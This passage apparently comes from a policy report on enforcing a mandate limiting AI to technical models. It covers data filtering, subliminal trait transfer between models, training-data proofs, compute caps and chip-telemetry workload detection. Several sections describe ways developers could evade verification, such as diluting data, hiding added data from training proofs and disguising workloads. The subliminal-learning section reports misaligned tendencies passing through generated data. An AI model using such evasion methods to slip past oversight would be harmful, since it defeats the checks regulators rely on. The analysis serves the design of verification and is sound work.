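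How much large firms benefit from licensing depends on the strictness of the test as well as the fee. Under a lenient test of harm to users, the owner of a popular general assistant can afford to apply, gains an official approval it can advertise, and faces fewer small rivals. A strict test of human modeling would hurt that owner most, because the general assistant is its main product. An understaffed licensing office might still prefer the lenient test, since a few large, responsive licensees are easier to supervise than several thousand small ones.

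## Restrictions on training data

Of the five levers, a training-data rule comes closest to the aim of a technical-only mandate, because a language model's knowledge of people comes from what people have written. Adding a topic filter or renaming the product would not satisfy such a rule. The seller of the relabeled assistant would need new weights, trained without most of the conversations, novels and advice columns in the original training data. The rule could also apply to a model that the developer never sells.

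The drawback is that outsiders can't see the data, which may run to billions of documents and can vanish once training ends.

### Three ways to write the rule

A legislature could list forbidden sources, such as social media, recorded customer calls, dating profiles and therapy notes. Such a list is the easiest restriction to write and the cheapest to comply with. An inspector can search a developer's files for text from a named website, although copies often appear in larger collections under other names. But people reveal themselves in nearly every kind of source, so a developer barred from using a social network's posts would still have novels, court records, biographies and the comments under news articles.

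Such a list might have only a narrow effect, as an experiment on proteins suggests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a 650-million-parameter model trained without certain families of viral proteins performed worse on those families but hardly worse on other viral proteins. If language models behave similarly, excluding social media from training data would remove slang and current gossip but leave other sources from which a model could learn most of the same things about jealousy or persuasion.

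A law could instead list permitted sources, such as protein databases, machine-checked proofs, physics papers and open-source code, and forbid everything else until a regulator adds it. As with a license, the developer then has to justify each new source. The protein model passes easily. The coding assistant passes only if the list also includes the example conversations that developers usually use to train a model to follow English instructions. Developers can relabel datasets instead of products, for example by filing a general collection of web pages under "engineering documentation." To catch this, an inspector has to open the files and not just read their names.

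The third version caps the share of human-related text, say at 1%. This allows for the stray personal remarks that turn up in any large collection. (A since-revoked US executive order of 2023 used a vaguer share test, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data.") But the cap could still let in a large amount of text about people. Developers measure text in tokens, the fragments that a language model reads and predicts. Under a 1% cap, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens could include 170 billion tokens about people, equivalent to 1.7 million novels of 100,000 tokens each.

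A developer can also meet a percentage cap without removing anything, by adding technical text. If it has 100 billion tokens of conversation and 900 billion of technical text, conversation makes up 10% of the total. Generating another 9 trillion tokens of computer code lowers that share to 1%. A cap on the absolute amount of human-related text would prevent this, but it would not solve the harder problem of deciding which text counts.

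All three versions also need to cover any earlier models a model was built from. Otherwise, a developer could take the weights of an existing chatbot, continue training them only on physics, and truthfully report that its new training data contained nothing about people. The law would have to count all the data used to train the weights, starting from their random initialization. A company whose current models were all built from general ones would have to start again, and it would fight hard for an exemption for old weights.

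### People in technical text

Even a strict list of technical sources includes a lot of information about people. On programming forums, people answering a question guess what the asker has misunderstood or lose patience, and askers apologize for not reading the manual. Programmers leave comments in their code to warn colleagues, excuse shortcuts and complain about customers. Good textbook authors predict where students will go wrong. Some software models human behavior, such as a program that selects the video most likely to keep someone watching.

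Even short passages in training data can affect what a model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few French words. One of the paper's sample documents, from an experiment on removing medical knowledge, is about growing vegetables in water but mentions E. coli and salmonella. A filter that works on whole documents has to either discard the farming article or keep its mentions of bacteria.

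A finer filter can remove only the offending words. For the coding assistant, this would mean stripping comments and discussion from the code. But programmers use comments to explain what a program is for, and an assistant that has never read such explanations would probably struggle to match a request in English to the right code.

### What filtering has removed so far

The largest open experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), tested filtering out biology that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their strict filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version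 sent flagged documents in the final phase to a second program that judged their meaning, and removed about 5% of them.

The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer to a biology question separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

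Rathi and Radford tried to filter medicine out of training data while keeping biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. With token filtering, their largest model was only about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. In both cases the gap grew with model size, which is encouraging for using filtering on much larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other sciences held up, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

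Some critics of filtering expect that a model needs to know a subject to handle it safely. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A technical assistant that knew little about relationships might therefore still recognize a question about a divorce and decline it, as a licensing office would want.

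These results have two limits that matter for a mandate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer biology questions well when given the relevant passage. A firm could likewise give a compliant model a psychology handbook and a customer's message history. Later fine-tuning can also reverse filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but in *DETER* (2026), about 100,000 tokens of medical articles brought a filtered model level with an unfiltered one.

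### Why knowledge of people may be harder to remove

Weapons biology and medicine are easy to filter because they have their own vocabulary and journals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked. They think filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, and they cite earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behavior.

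A filter could probably remove much of what a psychology course teaches, because that knowledge is precise. But a model can learn from almost any story that people resent being cheated or change the subject when embarrassed, and no list of terms would find every such passage. No experiment so far appears to have removed text about people in general and then measured how well the model predicted them. Until someone runs one, the success of filtering biology text is weak evidence that filtering would limit a model's ability to predict people.

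The closest result is discouraging, though it concerns something narrower. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on removing discussions of AI from a training set, mainly to see whether models would behave better. Filtering brought only marginal gains over adding positive examples and hardly changed the models' scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Those scores describe the personality a model displays and don't show how much it knows about other people's personalities.

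Removing human modeling might also damage a model's ability to understand language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) examines language models' ability to reason about what others believe and their ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Switching off parts of a network that served the first ability also affected the second. The paper calls the evidence suggestive, and one part of the network did not have the predicted effect. But if the two abilities depend on the same parts of the network, a data rule that succeeded in removing the first would produce a coding assistant that takes every request literally. Kumar and Garrabrant expected roughly this trade-off.

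Losing data could also harm models more over time. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when a developer had plenty of computing power but was short of text, models benefited from documents that developers normally discard, including some whose words the experimenters had shuffled. The study's filters selected for quality, and filtering by subject might have different effects. Still, losing any large category of text will hurt a developer that is running out of it.

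### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which opens a way around all three data rules. A company could train a general chatbot on everything it can find, have it write a trillion tokens of code and physics exercises, and train a "technical" model only on those. Every document would be technical, even though the chatbot that wrote it had been trained on a great deal of text about people.

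Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that data generated by a model can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, and ask it for its favorite animal. Some students name the cat far more often than they did before fine-tuning. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a tendency toward misaligned behavior can also be passed on, and the data can be code or written-out reasoning.

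Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a low-compute method called LoRA, but disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also tended to vanish if the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get the effect while fine-tuning all the weights of a small model.

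A developer complying with a mandate would train its student from scratch, so the important case is a teacher and student with different weights and training histories. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect might need a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between models from two families, OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between families. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than every student in the comparison group, typically by about 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. A smaller test could easily miss an effect of that size, so the two findings may not conflict.

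Cleaning the data is not a reliable remedy. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models often acquired the trait even from paraphrased data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), however, reports a method that detected and blocked the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

The experiments in which number lists passed on a fondness for cats don't show that such lists could pass on the ability to predict people, which is a much larger thing to transmit. Ordinary text is probably a more important channel. A chatbot's physics explanations, for example, are full of plain-English judgments about what readers will find confusing. A data rule could deal with both channels by allowing model-written text only if the model that wrote it also complied. An inspector would then need the training history of that model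 and of any earlier models whose text it was trained on.

### What developers have to disclose

Regulators already receive some information about training data, but far less than any of these rules would require. The AI Act requires a summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) sets out its form. The template first covers the provider, the model, the types of data and their overall size. For text collected from the web, providers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lighter duty for small companies. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline." According to Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), the duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and older ones have until August 2, 2027.

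WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the training data summary is meant to help enforce other laws, such as copyright. A newspaper can check whether its domain is listed. However, someone checking a technical-only mandate would learn that a model was trained on a large forum, but not how much of the forum was about software and how much was about workplace relationships. The summary would also omit the smaller 90% of domains, so a developer could collect advice columns from thousands of minor sites without listing them.

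California's AB 2013 is vaguer. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, a developer must post documentation about its training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians, including a "high-level summary of the datasets." The law lists twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says the legislature replaced an earlier requirement to describe each dataset, partly to protect trade secrets. Some developers may now argue that one collective summary is enough. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

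The encyclopedia entry *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* recounts that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, challenged the law as unconstitutionally vague and as a threat to its trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic complied, which legal commentators thought weakened the trade-secret claim. But the law only required developers to summarize their training data. A rule restricting that data would require them to open the files themselves, which would make the trade-secret argument much stronger.

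### Drawing a random sample

An inspector with access to the files doesn't need to read them all. Suppose 0.1% of the documents break the rule and the inspector draws 3,000 at random. By the same formula that gave the odds for test purchases, the chance of drawing at least one forbidden document is

$$P = 1-(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

As a rule of thumb, the number of documents to sample is about three divided by the share of bad documents, and the size of the whole collection hardly matters. If the share is 0.1%, the sample is 3,000 documents, which one person could read in 100 hours at two minutes each. A share of 0.01% requires 30,000.

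If an inspector samples 3,000 documents from a collection of five billion and finds no forbidden ones, the collection could still contain a few million, since even 0.1% of it is five million. Finding a single forbidden document doesn't prove much either, because no filter is perfect. The law would have to permit some rate of error, and the inspector would have to show that the developer exceeded it. Distinguishing a share of 0.2% from a permitted 0.1% takes a sample of about 9,000 documents, at the same risks of error as for the test purchases. Inspectors would also have to agree on which documents to count as forbidden. They can check whether a document mentions a forbidden website, but two careful people could easily disagree about whether a forum post on managing a software team is human-related.

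This assumes that the sample comes from the data the developer used for training. If the developer shows inspectors a clean copy instead, they have no chance of finding a violation, however many documents they read. If there is a 50% chance that a cheating developer has such a copy, the inspector's 95% chance of detecting a violation falls to just under 48%, and a sample of a million documents could raise it only to 50%. Enforcement money should therefore go first to verifying that the model was trained on the files being inspected.

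### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince an outsider that particular data produced a given set of weights. The outsider could in principle repeat the training and compare the results, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for checks that need a small fraction of that.

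Before training, the developer computes each document's hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. It combines the hashes with a small random number of its own to make a seed, which determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Afterward, it gives the inspector the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

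The seed makes it hard to invent an innocent dataset later. If the developer swaps one document for another, the seed changes, so the reading order changes too, and the new order no longer fits the checkpoints. To test the fit, the inspector relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, the memory score is

$$M(d,W) = \overline{L}(W) - L(d,W),$$

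where $L(d,W)$ is the model's prediction error on the document and $\overline{L}(W)$ is its average error on similar documents that the developer held back from training. A high score means that the model does suspiciously well on $d$. If the developer has told the truth, the average score for a batch of documents is highest at the first checkpoint after the model read them and then fades.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to a billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in the larger models. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% of the computing power used in training. The tests exposed a developer that had spliced two training runs together, one that had made up checkpoints, and one that had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. If a stretch of training looks suspicious,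 the inspector can repeat only that stretch.

These checks are weakest against secretly added data, which is how a developer would cheat on a technical-only mandate. The memory test can't reveal documents that the inspector doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues could still detect a 5% addition of data in one stretch of training, because the weights moved further than they should have and repeating the stretch gave a different result. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection. It is unclear whether that amount could teach a model much about people, but GPT-2's French is a reason not to rule it out.

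The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, because nobody knows those answers in advance. The scores used to train assistants often reflect what people liked, so this stage may teach a model more about its audience per token than any other. The inspector needs to see the developer's weights, data and code, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training. Choi and colleagues describe their checks as a first proposal that has not been proven secure.

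### Records made during training

More recent work has the developer create evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method meant to make published research easier to trust, which a regulator could also use. A program running alongside the training process records every update in a chain of signed entries. Each entry contains short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and of the data used. The program also repeats randomly chosen updates to check that the recorded data turns the old weights into the new ones.

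Secretly added data is much harder to hide from this system, because it changes the weights in a way that training on the recorded data would not. If the program repeats 1% of updates, a developer that cheated on 300 updates would have only about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of escaping detection, even without the fingerprints. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of added, removed or swapped data in amounts large enough to influence a model. They also confirm that the tests of Choi and colleagues can't reliably detect additions. In models with up to two billion parameters, the recording slowed training by at most 19% when they split the work across chips.

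A model with two billion parameters is small compared with a leading general model, though nothing in the design obviously rules out larger ones. The recording program is a more serious concern because it runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge its behavior or take it apart. That assumption is reasonable for a graduate student who wants a place on a leaderboard, but a company trying to save its main product would put far more effort into breaking the program. One possible remedy is to check the hashes against logs kept by the chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes.

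Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee but requires much more computation. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could keep its data and weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can certify every step of a training run on data the developer committed to in advance. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it changes only a small part of the model. Proving a full training run still takes too much computation, and *ZKPROV* (2025) judged these methods generally unable to scale to large language models.

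Proofs that require less computation also certify less. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove that its model reaches a certain score on declared pieces of text. This is useful against a company that exaggerates its training, but it doesn't rule out undeclared data, since a model can score well on physics papers even if it was also trained on millions of non-technical documents.

A share cap might be the restriction best suited to cryptographic verification, because the inspector needs only one number. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions protocols that certify statistical properties of a dataset without revealing the data. A developer could use one to prove that a government-approved classifier flags less than 1% of its data as human-related, without showing officials any trade secrets. The developer would also have a strong incentive to rewrite the conversations in its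 data until the classifier no longer flagged them.

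## Conditions tied to computing power

A compute-linked condition attaches a duty, a license or a prohibition to the number of operations in a training run, or to the chips that perform them. It relies on the fact that a data center is much harder to hide than a folder of text. Governments already use such conditions for general AI safety. They are harder to use for a technical-only mandate, because the number of operations does not depend on whether a model is learning a technical subject such as chemistry or a social skill such as flirting.

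### Why regulators count operations

A government can count chips or refuse to let a company buy them because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in minutes. Rules for AI chips also would not affect most of the electronics industry. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

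The supply of AI chips is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the advanced processors in them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. This account comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues think that a data center with more than 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

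An inspector can estimate the operations in a training run from the hardware:

$$C = n\,r\,u\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ the operations each can perform per second, $u$ the share of that speed they reach in practice, and $t$ the length of the run in seconds. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years. Since $u$ can't exceed 1, an inspector who has counted the chips knows the most that a developer could have computed in a given period, even if the developer reveals nothing else. In practice, regulators have not gone this far. American and European rules have relied on developers' own figures without any independent technical check, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out.

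A rule based on compute can also apply before a model exists, whether or not the developer plans to release it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. A developer does know in advance roughly how many operations training will use, because it has to reserve the chips. Compute is therefore one of the few measures that regulators can use to cover in-house models from the start.

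### What the total leaves out

The rule of thumb for training compute, $C \approx 6ND$, depends only on the number of parameters ($N$) and the number of training tokens ($D$), not on what the tokens are about.

A scientific model and a general language model can take the same amount of computing power to train, so an inspector who knew only the totals could not tell which was which. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, for example, has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on a trillion tokens of protein sequences. The formula gives $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which agrees with the estimate in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A model of the same size trained on a trillion tokens of novels and advice columns would need the same amount. Epoch AI compares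 the protein model's scale to that of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that could write essays and hold a simple conversation.

A mandate therefore has to specify the subject separately or apply to all subjects. A legislature could cap computing power for every model regardless of subject, set a lower cap for general-purpose models than for technical ones, or let developers use large clusters only for declared technical work.

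### One cap for every model

The MIRI draft is the most detailed plan for a single cap. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The main cap is low by the standards of the leading developers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap by mid-2025.

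Before starting a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying behavior.

The articles of the agreement, appended to Scher and colleagues' report, allow for narrow systems. The technical body could authorize exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exception could let a run exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval in the monitored range. A separate article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modeling, if the work does not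 advance general cognitive abilities.

The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B falls in the monitored range, and a successor with twice the compute would be illegal without one of these exceptions. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for models of biological sequences grew by a factor of 8 to 10 each year over the six years before its survey. If that growth continued, a cap without exceptions would block the leading protein models within months.

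Under the draft, officials would decide what counts as narrow by examining the code and the data, without a formula, so the amount of compute only determines which projects they look at. A technical-only mandate could use compute the same way. Few organizations can afford a run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a regulator could examine each of those runs much more closely than it could thousands of small ones. The regulator would still need the data audits that a training-data rule requires.

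On its own, however, the single cap would do nearly the opposite of a technical-only mandate. It would leave existing chatbots in use, and Scher and colleagues mention ChatGPT as a legitimate reason to keep chips running. The relabeled assistant could therefore stay in use without the new label. The draft would also restrict technical work, namely research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. MIRI designed the draft to prevent superintelligence and has no particular objection to AI that talks to people.

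A fixed cap also becomes less strict over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years at the slowest of these rates and in less than seven months at the fastest. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. A technical-only mandate would presumably let that research continue, so small general models under a fixed cap would get better at modeling people every year.

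### A lower cap for general-purpose models

Separate caps for technical and general-purpose models would fit the mandate better than a single cap. For example, a legislature might allow technical models up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and general-purpose models only up to 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers could then scale up the protein model considerably.

Only one government rule appears to have set a separate compute threshold for a particular subject, and it was stricter on scientific models. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data," the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their security measures, who held the weights and the models' safety test results. The order did not ban training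 such models. The thresholds were provisional until the Secretary of Commerce defined new ones, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The thresholds in these and other rules differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The times in the table are calculated for the same 16 H100s running at half speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Rules that use this figure |
|---|---|---|
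| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 week | MIRI draft: monitoring starts |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 weeks | MIRI draft: limit on further training of existing models; EU: part of the test for general-purpose models; Order 14110: reports on biological models |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years | MIRI draft: prohibition |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 years | EU: presumption of systemic risk; Sanders–Casar bill: pause |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 200 years | Order 14110: reports on all models |

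#### Diluting the data

Epoch AI found that the order's biological threshold may miss some models trained on large amounts of biological data, because it covers only models trained "primarily" on such data. A language model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP typically uses about ten trillion tokens, so its training data could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in public databases and still be mostly non-biological. The model would be below the general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and on one reading of the order the biological threshold would not apply to it, so its developer would not have to report it.

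If an average protein sequence takes 250 tokens, 7 billion sequences come to 1.75 trillion tokens, or 17.5% of the data. Training uses about the same number of operations on every token, so the proteins would also account for about 17.5% of the compute, or roughly 1.75 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is more than 17 times the threshold for a purely biological model.

Mixed models of this kind already existed. Galactica-120B, a 2022 language model for science, took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and learned partly from protein and gene databases. Epoch AI thought it probably fell outside the biological threshold because most of its data was text. Galactica came out before the order, so its developers can't have mixed the data to avoid reporting. Even while the order was in force, companies had little reason to do so, because complying only meant filing reports. A mandate that decided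 whether a company's main product was legal would give it a much stronger reason.

Under the two caps, a developer could pad its data with technical text, as it could under a percentage cap on data. Suppose it wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens of general human writing, which takes 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 24 times the general-purpose cap. If it adds slightly more than 4 trillion tokens of computer code, the data becomes "primarily" technical. The compute doubles to about 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the cap rises a thousandfold, so the model is well within it. Doubling the compute is expensive and might deter a developer if the two caps were close together, but the further apart they are, the stronger the incentive to qualify as technical.

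The legislature could close this gap by counting only the operations spent on restricted text:

$$C_h = 6\,N\,D_h,$$

where $D_h$ is the number of human-related tokens the model reads, counting repeats. In the example, $C_h$ stays at 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> however much code the developer adds. The same formula would have caught Epoch AI's hypothetical protein model. But $D_h$ depends on what is in the files, so an inspector could no longer work from a count of chips and would have to audit the data.

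A legislature could also sort models by output instead of data, using the EU's test of whether a model generates language. Diluting the data would then achieve nothing. But the coding assistant would fall under the lower cap because it writes English, and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is little compute for a system that is supposed to write reliable software.

### Retraining a model that passed

Caps on training compute are especially weak against someone who turns a permitted technical model into something else. Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, for example, even a firm that uses more than a third of the original training compute has to document only its changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup>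 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Training a mathematics model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One third of that compute, 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is enough to train the model on more than 3 trillion further tokens. A firm that wanted to turn the model into a companion might use a billion tokens of conversation, which would take 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of the original compute and far below the level at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft.

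The EU rule suits its purpose of sparing the many small firms that adapt existing models from the duties of a large developer. In a technical-only mandate, it would have the odd effect of allowing more compute for modifying a larger model. A better rule would withdraw a model's technical status as soon as anyone trained it on restricted data, however little compute they used. Enforcing this would again require knowing what the data was.

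A developer can also get better answers from a finished model, without changing its training compute, by letting it work on a problem for longer, as Anthropic did in its work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to running a model, which is when a human-facing system deals with people.

### Reserving large clusters for technical work

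A legislature could instead regulate access to the chips. Any organization with a large cluster would register it, and developers could use it only for projects they had declared technical.

The legislature would first have to decide which clusters count as large. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had fast enough internal networks. At the H100 speed that the MIRI draft uses, that is about 100,000 chips. The MIRI draft would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility open to inspection. The order was meant to help the government find the biggest clusters, while MIRI wants to prevent anyone from carrying out a prohibited training run unobserved. A mandate to stop the training of general models would need a threshold closer to MIRI's.

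Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already have much of the information that a regulator would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that they record what type of chips each customer uses, for how many hours and with what networking, because they need this for billing. They can also suspend an account. A law could require them to ask customers for the purpose of a large project and pass the answer to the regulator. Developers that own their chips would have to declare the purpose to the regulator themselves.

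An inspector could then compare the declaration with the amount of computation the hardware has performed. If a developer declares a protein model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the run should take about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the cluster has performed 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, most of its work went into something else. There may be an innocent explanation, since research involves many failed runs and preliminary experiments, but the developer would have to produce records of them. Inspectors could also repeat parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same result, one of the methods the MIRI draft lists.

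The comparison would not expose a developer that trained a model of the declared size on the wrong subject. Training on a trillion tokens of private messages takes as many operations as training the same model on a trillion tokens of protein sequences. To detect the violation, the inspector needs proof of which data the developer used, and the methods for that are still immature.

Relying on declared purposes also raises the same problem as scientific whaling permits. A developer of general-purpose models could honestly declare that it is researching mathematical reasoning and train the model it would have trained anyway. To refuse, the regulator would need a definition of a technical model, and the cluster rule would only be a way to enforce that definition.

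Barnett's proposal has a related problem, even though it aims to restrain AI development as a whole. Barnett argues that some training runs should go ahead, such as small ones and those "aimed at narrow, safe domains." Monitors must then verify that only approved work is running, which is much harder than checking that the chips are switched off.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means using power draw or other hardware signals to infer whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. It matters for compute rules because a firm might claim its chips only run finished models when they are training a new one.

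An electricity meter for a whole building isn't enough because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or molecular dynamics. Under a technical-only mandate, relying on such a meter would direct suspicion at the very work the law was meant to protect. Two studies from 2026 show that measurements on individual chips are much more informative.

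Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors built into Nvidia chips to take nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The readings contain no text, code or weights, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip down. The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the processors in large data centers. They recorded training 867 times, finished AI models in use 352 times, and other activity, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, 185 times. They then built a classifier to distinguish training from everything else.

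The classifier was right 98.2% of the time in ordinary conditions. It recognized 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy as thirty. Classifiers trained on one data center chip were usually more than 90% accurate on another, but they did much worse when moved between consumer and data center chips. A regulator would therefore want examples from every type of chip it planned to monitor.

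These readings reach the regulator through the operator's computer, so on their own they can't be checked without relying on the firm's word. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a protected mechanism in the hardware would guarantee them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this assumption by measuring from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. Their main dataset has 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They recorded each model while it answered questions and during three kinds of training.

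Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. This is a good result for an inspector who trusts only the regulator's own equipment. However, they tested only one type of chip, and nobody yet knows how well the method works on others. An inspector would also need physical access to the machines, probably all the time. In both studies, deliberately disguising the work sometimes lowered the detection rate.

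#### How many alarms would be false

An accuracy of 98% sounds high enough to base a prosecution on, but the value of an alarm depends on how common violations are. Suppose that a regulator monitors 1,000 sites that all claim to run only finished models, and that 10 of them are secretly training new ones. With Rahman and Tajdari's figures, the classifier flags 98.9% of the 10 violators, or about 10 sites. It also flags 3.06% of the 990 honest ones, or about 30. The share of alarms that are correct is

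$$\frac{10 \times 0.989}{10 \times 0.989 + 990 \times 0.0306} \approx \frac{9.9}{9.9 + 30.3} \approx 0.25.$$

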